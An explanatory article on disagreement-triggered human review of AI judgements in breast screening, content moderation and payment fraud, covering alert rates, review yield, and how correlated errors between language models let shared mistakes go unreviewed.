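# The operational economics of sending cases to human reviewers when AI models disagree

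## What disagreement-triggered review is and where it is used

In disagreement-triggered review, an organisation obtains two or more judgements of the same case and sends the case to a person when they differ. The judgements may come from different AI models, several runs of one model, or a model and a human reader. When they match, the organisation usually acts on them without a further check. Breast screening in the United Kingdom works this way with two human readers, and several studies have replaced one of them with an AI model. In content moderation and fraud detection, disagreement-triggered review exists mostly in research and proposals. Human reviewers in those fields usually receive cases that a single model has scored as risky or doubtful.

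When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, and a person who looks at the case may be able to correct the error. Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because both judges may be wrong.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a bank customer orders a transfer to an account she has never paid before. One model scores the payment based on its size, timing and destination. Another scores the customer's behaviour while she was logged in. Each model flags the transfer if its score is above a set threshold, called the model's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate payments.

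The system then compares the two models' results. If neither model flags the transfer, the bank sends the money. If both do, the bank refuses the transfer. If only one does, the transfer goes to a human reviewer. The rule that sends a case to a person when judgements of it differ is called the disagreement trigger, and a case it sends is called an alert.

The alert joins a queue. A reviewer opens it, may call the customer, and releases or refuses the payment. The bank can hold the payment for only so long. The hold window is the time a case may wait before the system must act without review, and the default action is what happens to a case that nobody reviews, or nobody reviews in time. Releasing late cases by default lets honest customers' payments through, but also lets fraud through when reviewers are busy. Refusing them stops that fraud but also blocks legitimate payments. The bank can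 later use the reviewer's verdict to retrain its models, though such verdicts cover only the payments on which the models disagreed.

Over a day of 10,000 transfers, 100 of them fraudulent, the two models might divide the cases like this:

| Flags | Fraudulent | Honest | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 70 | 195 | Refuses the payment |
| One model only | 20 | 600 | Sends it to a reviewer |
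| Neither model | 10 | 9,105 | Releases the payment |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, is 1%. Each model has a sensitivity of 80%, because it flags 80 of the 100 frauds, and a specificity of 95%, because it leaves 9,405 of the 9,900 honest payments alone. The trigger produces 620 alerts, an alert rate of 6.2%. Only 20 of those alerts are frauds, so the yield, the share of alerts that are truly positive, is about 3%, and reviewers clear 30 honest payments for each fraud they find.

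Reviewers never see the remaining errors, because the models agree on them. Both models miss the same 10 frauds and wrongly flag the same 195 honest payments, which makes 205 agreed errors. Even so, if the reviewers make no mistakes, the bank misses 10 frauds instead of the 20 it would miss with either model alone, and wrongly refuses 195 payments instead of 495. This improvement requires 620 reviews a day.

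If a review takes five minutes and ten reviewers each have six hours for the work, the review budget is 720 cases. Utilisation, the work arriving divided by the work the team can do, is then 86%. An increase in the alert rate from 6.2% to 7.5% would raise it above 100%. The bank can learn about agreed errors only from an audit sample, a random draw from the cases that raised no alert. A hundred such cases would contain about two agreed errors on average, nearly always honest payments wrongly refused. Only about one in a thousand unalerted cases is a missed fraud.

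### Whose judgements differ

Four kinds of disagreement trigger review in practice and research. The system may compare the outputs of two different models, or of several runs of one model with the same or different prompts. It may also compare a model's output with a first human reader's judgment, or with a decision that people have already made.

*When Models Disagree* (2026) compares labels from four different large language models (LLMs) to analyze public comments. The method sorts comments by whether the models agree, split two ways on theme, disagree more deeply on theme, or disagree about the commenter's stance. Each model then sees all four labels in shuffled order and gives a revised one. Human reviewers focus on the comments on which the models still disagree. The comparison with a human annotator covered 40 comments, which is enough to illustrate the procedure but too few to estimate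 how much it would save.

Copies of a single model are easier to obtain. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one small model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five different sets of instructions, so that each copy focused on one of harm, free expression, context, community norms or law. Each copy voted to keep or remove a post, and a case counted as a disagreement when fewer than four of the five agreed. In an offline test on 1,000 posts, they measured how well several signals identified the posts on which human annotators had differed most. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen contested post above a randomly chosen uncontested one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The evenness of the five votes scored 0.66, agreement across ten repeated runs of one copy 0.64, and one copy's stated confidence 0.61. Also accounting for the similarity of the copies'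 written reasons raised the score to 0.72. These differences are modest given that the five-copy method needs five model calls per post instead of one, and the test measured how well the signals predicted human disagreement, not model error.

The usual alternative is a confidence trigger, which needs only one model and sends a case to a person when that model's own score is too uncertain to act on. It misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments for which the share of human raters calling each one toxic was known. The model's confidence was no help in finding the comments that divided the raters, with an AUROC of 0.46. The AUROC was 0.75 when the same model was asked about six narrower attributes, such as insult or threat, and comments were ranked by how undecided its answers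 were. However, the set deliberately contained many contested comments, and on a smaller set of 435 the gap shrank, with AUROCs of 0.56 for confidence and 0.61 for the attribute answers.

Yadav also assigned assumed costs to wrongful removals, missed harm and human review, and by that measure the model's plain confidence was the better guide to which cases a person should see. Even with the same model, a platform may therefore need a different trigger depending on whether it wants reviewers to settle contested speech or prevent expensive mistakes.

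Disagreement and confidence triggers are both rules written in advance. Learning-to-defer methods instead train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person.

### Breast screening

The guidance of the NHS Breast Screening Programme in England, updated in September 2024, requires two readings of every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The programme's software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and the guidance cites evidence that such blind reading raises sensitivity but somewhat lowers specificity. Services do not have to use blind reading, and even where they do, the second reader may learn the first opinion from paperwork, so the two human judgements are not always independent.

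When the readers differ, the case can go to arbitration, a further human reading that settles it, done by a third reader in some services and a small panel in others. Each service sets its own policy, and some also arbitrate cases where both readers saw an abnormality or the woman reported a symptom. These policy differences affect any comparison of alert rates. With two human readers, a London centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9% of cases to arbitration, while one that arbitrated every proposed recall sent 11.3%, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

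The guidance also states that an arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of screening, only its specificity. A cancer that both readers miss never reaches the arbitrator, because the readers agree. Readers should get the result to the woman within two weeks of her appointment. If they miss that limit, no decision is made automatically, and she gets her result late.

The process already has two readers and a way to settle their differences, so an AI model can replace one reader without much redesign. Warren and colleagues did this retrospectively for 50,000 women, pairing the original first reader's decision with the model's. Cases went to arbitration when the model and the first reader disagreed, except at the centre that arbitrated all recalls. Pairs of readers arbitrated the cases under study conditions, with no effect on the women's care.

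de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe live use of the remaining form, in which a model differs from a decision already made. At NHS Grampian in Scotland in 2023, two people read each mammogram as usual and the programme reached its decision. Readers saw the model's opinion only if it favoured recall and they had decided against it. That happened in 1,345 of 10,889 cases, and the extra review led to 55 recalls and 11 cancers. The trigger worked in one direction only: when people recalled a woman whom the model would have passed, nobody looked again. Those counts come from actual care, while the study's figures for saved workload rest on simulated workflows.

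A much larger trial, EDITH, is under way but has not reported results. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). One group receives ordinary double reading. In another, AI replaces the second reader. In a third, AI first sorts mammograms by likelihood of cancer, then one person reads the low-likelihood images and two read the high-likelihood ones. Human arbitrators review disagreements over recall, as well as every image with a very high AI score, even when no one disagrees.

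### Content moderation

Platforms' published accounts of their own systems mostly point to confidence triggers. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes automated systems that check content before it appears. If they find no violation, the content is published by default. If they find a possible violation, they remove the content when confidence is high and otherwise pass it to moderators. TikTok may also review a video again because many people have watched it, which is a trigger based on reach.

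Meta comes closer to a second check. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) mention higher confidence thresholds and, "in some cases", several layers of review before a removal, but don't specify whether those layers are models or people. They also describe LLMs that take items out of the human review queue when highly confident that the items break no rule. If another model put the item in the queue, this reverses the disagreement trigger, because the disagreement between the models closes the case instead of sending it to a person.

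Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to AI-first enforcement in which people still make high-impact decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts. Meta compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers to test the system before deployment, not as a rule for handling individual posts. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that LLMs have already replaced roughly half of the company's human moderation requests. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and points to lower error rates.

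The delivery company DoorDash runs its models in sequence. Pereira's *SafeChat* describes fast internal models that filter obvious cases and an LLM that scores the nuanced ones. Some messages go to a second model because they are hard, before any disagreement has arisen. None of these accounts describes a rule that sends a post to a person because two models differ, so the evidence for such a rule in moderation comes from research data sets.

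### Payment fraud

*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for using the trigger in banking. Traditional wire fraud took two or three days of emails and trust-building. Fraud with deepfakes, meaning synthetic voices or video of real people, often takes under 90 minutes, and some impersonations of executives produce a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes. Stolen money is also hard to recover. In a survey cited in the paper, only 22% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of their losses in 2024, down from 41% a year earlier. The paper concludes that "latency has replaced model accuracy as the primary vulnerability", and that a bank benefits more from gaining time than from improving its predictions.

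Models trained on the same past data can fail together, so adding more of them may not help. Jagtiani and colleagues propose that banks expect their models to disagree under uncertainty and use that disagreement to trigger friction and human intervention. Friction is a deliberate obstacle, such as calling the requester on a number already on file, which they estimate takes about three minutes. The call can show whether the real person asked for the payment, information that none of the models had.

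This is a proposal, and its evidence is thin. The article credits British banks' investment in detection and intervention for a 20% fall in cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending money themselves. But losses fell by only 2%, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth, and the figures don't separate the effects of delay and better detection. The article also describes a hypothetical bank with 800 alerts a day, where an AI assistant halves the number of manual reviews and cuts each from 15 minutes to 9. This would reduce daily work from 200 hours to 60, but the footnote for the halving cites a software vendor's post about security logs. The bank's alerts don't come from disagreement between models, and even the article's 90-day plan relies on traffic-light warnings about payment speed, counterparty and size.

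A bank can delay a payment only if at least one of its models flags it, so the quality of the models still limits what delay can achieve.

### Four pressures on the arrangement

Whether disagreement-triggered review is worthwhile depends first on how many alerts it generates. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a calculation from historical cases in which replacing one of two screening readers with AI cut human readings before arbitration by 46.4% but raised arbitration readings by 60.3%. The added arbitration offsets some of the saved work, and it is harder and often has fewer people qualified to do it.

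Reviewers' mistakes can also undo the gain. The invented bank missed only 10 frauds because its reviewers caught all 20 that reached them. If they had caught half, it would have missed 20, as many as with a single model and no disagreement-triggered review.

The harm from delay varies widely by field. A mammogram can wait a few days for a third reader, but money lost to a fraudulent transfer may be unrecoverable within the hour, and more people see a harmful post the longer it stays up.

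Adversaries matter far more in fraud detection and content moderation than in cancer screening, where nobody is trying to evade detection. A fraudster can look for payments that every model passes, so no alert arises, or can send enough doubtful payments to fill the review queue and wait for the default action.

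## What disagreement between models reveals and what it misses

When two models each give a yes-or-no judgement, they either agree or disagree, so there is only one way to measure disagreement. With more models, or with models that give scores, there are several ways, and the choice can change which cases go to reviewers.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the vote split, the number of models on each side. Five models can vote 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and an organisation might send every 3–2 case to human reviewers.

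Vote entropy turns the split into a number. If a share p of the models votes yes, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Vote entropy, measured in bits, is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for 4–1, 0.97 for 3–2 and 1 for an even split. On a yes-or-no question, it ranks cases in the same order as the vote split.

Neither measure takes account of how sure each model was. The Jensen–Shannon measure does, because it uses the models' probabilities instead of their votes. It is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the models' own entropies. Rearranging gives an identity:

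entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement.

The left side is the system's total doubt about a case. On the right, the total splits into the doubt inside each model and the doubt that arises because the models differ. Four pairs of scores show how the parts can vary:

| Two models' scores | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement | Votes at a threshold of 0.5 |
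|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Split |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Same |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 (rounded) | Split |
| 0.99 and 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 | Same |

Ordering a review queue by disagreement can miss cases where all the models are uncertain. Suppose two models give one case confident but contradictory scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and both give another case 0.5. The average is 0.5 for each case, so the system's answer is equally uncertain, but the queue would put the first case near the top and the second at the bottom. Comparing votes can also mislead, because with a cutoff of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 raise an alert although they hardly differ, while scores of 0.99 and 0.55 don't.

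If the models output only yes or no, each one's entropy is zero, so disagreement equals total doubt. Breast screening is close to this, because a human reader records whether or not to recall the patient. Operators of a fraud or moderation system with several scores can rank cases by either disagreement or total doubt.

### Finding the system's errors

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) compared these two rankings in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*. They were motivated by deepfake detection, where newsrooms run automated detectors and can check only a few clips by hand. They kept the system's labels fixed and changed only the order of the review queue, so any difference in the errors caught came from the ranking.

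The cases were synthetic. Each was positive or negative with equal probability, and belonged to either an ordinary regime or a shifted one, in which the models' scores could scatter more. Each model's score was

a = yμ + u + ε,

where yμ pushes the score towards the right answer, u is an error that all the models share, and ε is an error private to one model. The scores are log-odds, so 0 means even odds. In the theoretical part of the paper, the system averages the scores and answers yes if the average is zero or more.

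If private errors are equally large in both regimes, scatter adds nothing to what the average score already shows, and ranking by the entropy of the average is optimal. If they are larger in the shifted regime, wide scatter is a sign of a shifted case, and a shifted case is more likely to be wrong than an ordinary one with the same average score. Disagreement then adds information, but only up to a limit:

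q₁ − q₀ ≤ 0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²).

Here q₁ and q₀ are the chances of error in the shifted and ordinary regimes at the same distance from the threshold, τ₁ and τ₀ are the standard deviations of the private errors, s is the standard deviation of the shared error, and M is the number of models.

The limit shrinks as M grows because averaging cancels private errors. The shared error remains, but it moves every model by the same amount and so adds no scatter. Adding models therefore makes it easier to tell which regime a case belongs to, but also reduces how much the regime affects the chance of error. In the paper's main simulations, s is 0.5 and τ₀ is 0.3. If τ₁ is three times τ₀, then by the formula, knowing the regime can change the chance of error by at most 22 percentage points with three models and 1.3 points with fifty.

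The simulations covered 40 combinations of ensemble size, from 3 to 50 models, and relative scatter, each repeated 200 times. Error rates ran from 2.3% to 9.7%, so a perfectly ordered queue would have fit every error within a 10% review budget. Ranking by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than ranking by entropy in all 40 combinations, by 13 to 65 percentage points. At the greatest scatter, the gap was 13 points with 3 models and 57 with 50. Ranking by disagreement raises the priority of cases where the models scatter but their average is safely on one side of the threshold, and lowers the priority of cases where all the models are close to it.

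Adding scatter to entropy helped little. A score derived from the equations of the simulated world beat entropy by at most 3.7 points.

The proof doesn't strictly cover the simulations, which average probabilities instead of log-odds. The two methods can give opposite answers. For example, log-odds of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, but the corresponding probabilities average above one half.

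The larger limitation is that the study used no trained detector, real cases or human reviewers. It counts the errors that reach the queue but can't show how many a reviewer would correct. Half the simulated cases were positive, a much higher share than in cancer screening or fraud detection. The smallest simulated ensemble had three models, and the study doesn't estimate how much a two-model trigger would lose. The result is still a good reason for an organisation that has its models' scores to test total doubt against disagreement on its own past cases.

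### Finding cases that divide people

Wawer and Chudziak found disagreement more useful when they tested five differently prompted copies of a model as moderators on 1,000 posts. Their best unsupervised signal combined the copies' votes with their written reasons, and it beat both vote entropy and stated confidence.

They converted each written reason into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the five lists were. They then sorted every post into one of four states, based on whether four of the five votes matched and whether the reasons' similarity passed a cut-off chosen using 200 other posts. The table gives the number of posts in each state and the average disagreement among human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

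| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | Convergent agreement: 41 posts, 0.59 | Divergent agreement: 197 posts, 0.34 |
| Votes split 3–2 | Convergent disagreement: 127 posts, 0.81 | Divergent disagreement: 635 posts, 0.73 |

People disagreed most about posts where the copies identified the same features but reached different verdicts. In one example, all the copies identified degrading language about a group in a political context. Those prompted to focus on harm and community norms marked the post for removal, while those prompted to focus on free expression and law marked it to be kept. People disagreed least when the copies reached the same verdict for different reasons.

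The votes alone would make a poor trigger for human review here, because 762 of the 1,000 posts split 3–2. The sample was stratified and doesn't represent ordinary traffic, but at this rate reviewers would have to check 76% of posts. The different prompts were also essential, because when all five copies had the same instructions, combining votes with reasons was no better than using the similarity of the reasons alone.

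These results don't contradict Bernardino and Aparicio's, because the two papers looked for different cases. A clip is either fake or real, and Bernardino and Aparicio looked for clips that the system had labelled wrongly. Wawer and Chudziak looked for the quarter of posts on which human annotators disagreed most. Such a post may have no right answer, so a model that removes it hasn't necessarily made an error. Annotators may also disagree because the post lacks context or some annotators were careless. In Yadav's comparison of triggers for toxic comments, the best signal likewise changed when the goal changed from finding contested comments to avoiding costly mistakes.

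### Finding cases where a second opinion would help

Correctly predicting that a model is wrong doesn't justify escalating the case if the next judge would also get it wrong. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a rule for when a small, cheap model should hand a question to a stronger one. Although the rule covers escalation to another model, the same reasoning applies to human review.

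The ideal rule would escalate when the strong model's chance of being right exceeds the weak model's by enough to justify the cost. Estimating those chances normally requires correct answers to learn from. Noorani and colleagues avoid this by treating the spread of the strong model's answers as a stand-in for the truth, which gives the score

(chance that the strong model differs from the weak answer) − (chance that two runs of the strong model differ from each other).

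Suppose the strong model answers A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, and the weak model has answered B. The first term is 0.90 and the second is 0.18, so the score is 0.72 and the question is worth escalating. If the strong model instead spreads its runs evenly over five answers, one of which is the weak model's, both terms are 0.80. The score is then zero because the strong model is guessing, even though the two models disagree in most runs.

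In use, the system predicts both terms from the question and the weak model's answer, so it calls the strong model only for questions it escalates. In offline tests on mathematics problems, the weak model alone got 38.0% right. Escalating 20% of the problems raised accuracy to 51.3% with this score and to 46.4% with plain disagreement. A predictor trained on correct answers to detect the weak model's errors reached 46.0%. At the same budget, the subtraction improved on plain disagreement by only 0.3 points on database queries and 0.1 points on programming tasks.

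If the next judge were a person, the second term would be the chance that two reviewers reach different verdicts. A contested post could then score low even though the models disagree about it, because one reviewer's verdict would do little to settle it. The method also misses mistakes that the strong model shares with the weak one, because predicted disagreement is low in those cases and the weak model's answer stands.

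The online furniture retailer Wayfair has tried to predict such joint failures directly. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a product photograph meets 11 rules for use as the main image. The system can assign the check to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without extended reasoning, the same model with reasoning, or a person. It uses learning to defer rather than a disagreement trigger. A small network, trained on 6,550 labelled examples, estimates each model option's chance of success and the chance that both will fail. The system sends an image to a person if joint failure looks likely or neither model option looks reliable.

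The router sent 305 of the 1,405 labelled test images to human reviewers. Both versions of the model had failed on 50.8% of those 305, compared with 20.9% of all the images. Reviewers therefore received about 155 of the 294 images that both versions got wrong, and the other 139 stayed with the models. A rule that always picked the better of the two versions could reach only 79.1% accuracy, because both were wrong on the remaining images.

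With human review, the router's accuracy rose to 82.8%. A simple confidence trigger reached 82.0% while sending slightly fewer images to people, so the router's higher accuracy could come entirely from the additional reviews. Its clearer benefit was a larger saving on reasoning costs. Both accuracy figures hold only if the human verdict is always right.

The joint failures were concentrated in rules that require judgement. On 17.4% of images, both versions failed the rule that the product must be the image's main focus, and they both failed three other subjective rules on 14% to 17% of images. They never failed together on the six objective rules, such as whether the image contains added text or a person.

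### Agreed errors

When models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to trigger a human review. An adversary can cause these shared errors, but they also occur without one, and more often than they would if the models erred independently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on some class of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

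p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from failing on the same cases. In the invented bank with 100 frauds a day, each model missed 20. Independent models would have missed 4 of the same frauds, but these two missed 10 of the same frauds, which implies a correlation of 0.375. Disagreement exposed the other 10 frauds that each model missed, or half of its misses.

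Gorbett and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap by asking 15 open-weight language models whether claims were true. They took each model's verdict both from its written answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Disagreement between two probes revealed on average only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. Both probes made the remaining errors.

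The formula also shows why correlation matters more as models improve. At an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.36, two models share about two and a half times as many errors as independent models would. At an error rate of 5%, they share about eight times as many. Better models agree on fewer errors overall, but the trigger can miss a larger share of the errors they still make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models in one set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models in the other, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design chose the same wrong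 option more often, as expected if shared training data and methods are partly responsible. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. On a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a payment, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

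Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that the nine were worth:

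9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

Disagreement flagged most of the errors in Kohli's study. The panel's majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, including 36.9% of the 681 items with any dissent and 9.1% of the 319 unanimous items. Sending every item with any dissent to reviewers would have given them about 251 of the 280 errors and missed about 29, but they would have had to review more than two thirds of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide human annotators, so a smaller share of ordinary cases should need review. If the models' errors had been independent, the models would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the unanimous items, rather than 9.1%.

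Repeated runs of one model can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 runs per question on four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the question results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate. Newer models do much better on such questions than these 2025 models, so the 48% isn't a guide to current error rates. The comparison still shows that a model can be more consistent without being more accurate, which would reduce alerts without reducing errors.

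Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because one of many models may guess correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a group of models the same 79 science questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. For every multiple-choice question, at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions (12.7%). In a larger group, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, and in another, all 18 failed on 7.9% of programming problems, though these rates come from only 17 and 5 failures. Disagreement would still flag some of these failures, since models that write their own answers can be wrong in different ways.

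Besides auditing random cases, an organisation can look for agreed errors by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which is proved without a human label. In three of Gorbett and colleagues' data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check proved errors in 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims. The check misses an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

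The other way is to review cases where the models agreed but at least one was unsure. This uses each model's uncertainty, which a pure disagreement score discards. Ranking jointly accepted claims by how close either probe was to its threshold identified false ones with an AUROC of up to 0.77 on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, the AUROC of this and the other methods tested fell to about 0.65.

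### What more diverse models gain

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared mistakes in the same tests by Gorbett and colleagues. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36 for one type of probe). With that type, mixed pairs both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With the other type, mixed pairs did worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%, partly because they included some less accurate models.

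Those models made errors on roughly a fifth of the claims, so many of their shared errors would have occurred by chance anyway. At lower error rates, the same reduction in correlation should remove a larger share of these errors. If two models each had an error rate of 5%, the formula implies that lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of their shared errors, compared with a sixth at 20%. None of these studies tested that prediction on a working review system.

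Using models from different companies also does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from competing companies. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

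Combining different models helps when they are equally good. Chen found that votes among three different models of similar accuracy were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best single model. Across all possible trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote on a hard test was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. With a disagreement trigger, a person settles the dispute, so weaker models can't outvote a strong one. But a weak second model still takes up reviewers' time by triggering alerts on cases that the stronger model had right.

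People may provide more independent judgements than models do. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators gave as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, about twice as much as the nine models. This estimate reflects how people differ from one another, not how their errors overlap with a model's, so it only suggests that a human reader paired with a model, as in breast screening, would share fewer errors than two models.

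An organisation that must use two models can learn more about their shared errors by testing them on its own labelled cases than by checking whether they come from the same family. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and data sets, a far larger difference than the one between same-family and mixed-family pairs.

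## How many alerts disagreement produces and how many are worth reviewing

The overlap between two models' errors also determines how much work reaches the reviewers.

### The alert rate

On a yes-or-no question with a right answer, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the models' error rates, and b the share of all cases on which both are wrong. The first model is then wrong alone on e₁ − b of the cases and the second on e₂ − b, which gives

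alert rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

The share of agreed errors is b. If the error rates e₁ and e₂ stay the same, each additional case that both models get wrong adds one agreed error and removes two alerts. The alert rate ranges from the difference between e₁ and e₂, when the weaker model repeats every error the better one makes, to e₁ + e₂, when the models never get the same case wrong.

An organisation can count its alerts without knowing the right answer to any case. One of the two models is wrong in every alert, so their average error rate must be at least half the alert rate. The alert count doesn't limit how high the error rate can be, because no alert is raised when both models give the same wrong answer. The formula fails when a question has more than two possible answers, since both models can then be wrong and still disagree.

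### A worked example

Suppose a platform runs two models on 100,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each model catches 900 of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 2,970 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Their judgements overlap like this:

| Flags | Harmful | Harmless | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 850 | 1,000 | Blocks the case |
| One model only | 100 | 3,940 | Sends it to a reviewer |
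| Neither model | 50 | 94,060 | Lets it through |

Each model makes 3,070 errors, an error rate of 3.07%, and 1,050 of those errors are common to both. The formula gives an alert rate of 3.07 + 3.07 − 2.10 = 4.04%, or 4,040 alerts a day. Of those, 100 are harmful, a yield of about 2.5%. At three minutes each, the alerts take 202 reviewer-hours a day, the work of 34 people who each review for six hours. Each harmful case found this way therefore takes about two hours of review.

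These numbers are invented, but the overlap is realistic. It implies error correlations of 0.44 on harmful cases and 0.32 on harmless ones, which are within the range of average correlations, 0.26 to 0.44, that Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models.

If the alert rate falls by half, the models may have improved, or they may have become more alike, for instance because their developers retrained both on the same data. The table compares these possibilities and also includes a pair of models whose errors are independent within each class of case.

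| | Errors per model | Alerts | Harmful cases among alerts | Agreed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3,070 | 4,040 | 100 | 1,050 |
| Better models, half the errors | 1,535 | 2,020 | 50 | 525 |
| Equally accurate but more alike | 3,070 | 1,980 | 40 | 2,080 |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 3,070 | 5,942 | 180 | 99 |

The better models and the more similar ones would each send reviewers about 2,000 alerts, with a yield of 2% to 2.5%. But the similar models would make four times as many agreed errors, which raise no alert. A falling alert rate is therefore no evidence that a system has become safer, and the pair with the most alerts has the fewest agreed errors.

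Reviewers' time may be better spent on cases that both models flag. The original models jointly flag 1,850 cases, which the platform blocks automatically, and 1,000 of those are harmless. Reviewing them would correct 1,000 errors, while reviewing all 4,040 disagreement alerts would correct 100 if the platform would otherwise let disputed cases through. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful case than to block a harmless one. Breast screening services that arbitrate every proposed recall already review cases where both readers agree on recall.

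### Base rate and operating point

The yield depends on how often the models split on each kind of case. If π is the base rate, d₁ the share of harmful cases on which the models differ and d₀ the share of harmless ones, then

yield = πd₁ / [πd₁ + (1 − π)d₀].

In the example, d₁ is 10% and d₀ is 3.98%. Keeping both fixed and changing only the base rate gives these results for 100,000 cases:

| Base rate | Alerts | Harmful cases among alerts | Yield | Review time per harmful case found |
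|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,986 | 10 | 0.25% | 20 hours |
| 1% | 4,040 | 100 | 2.5% | 2 hours |
| 10% | 4,582 | 1,000 | 22% | 14 minutes |

When harmful cases become ten times rarer, the review workload falls by only 1%, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless cases, and the number of those hardly changes. The platform therefore needs about as many reviewers to find a tenth as many harmful cases.

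For the same reason, a test set with many positive cases can make a trigger look far better than it would be in use. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) tested a classifier on synthetic accounts, 20% of them suspicious. At one threshold it flagged 60% of the suspicious accounts and 15% of the benign ones, so half of its flags were right. The paper compares this with an estimated yield below one in twenty for banks' existing alerts, but warns that a lower base rate would reduce the classifier's yield. If 1% of accounts were suspicious, the same error rates would give a yield of 3.9%, no better than that of the existing alerts.

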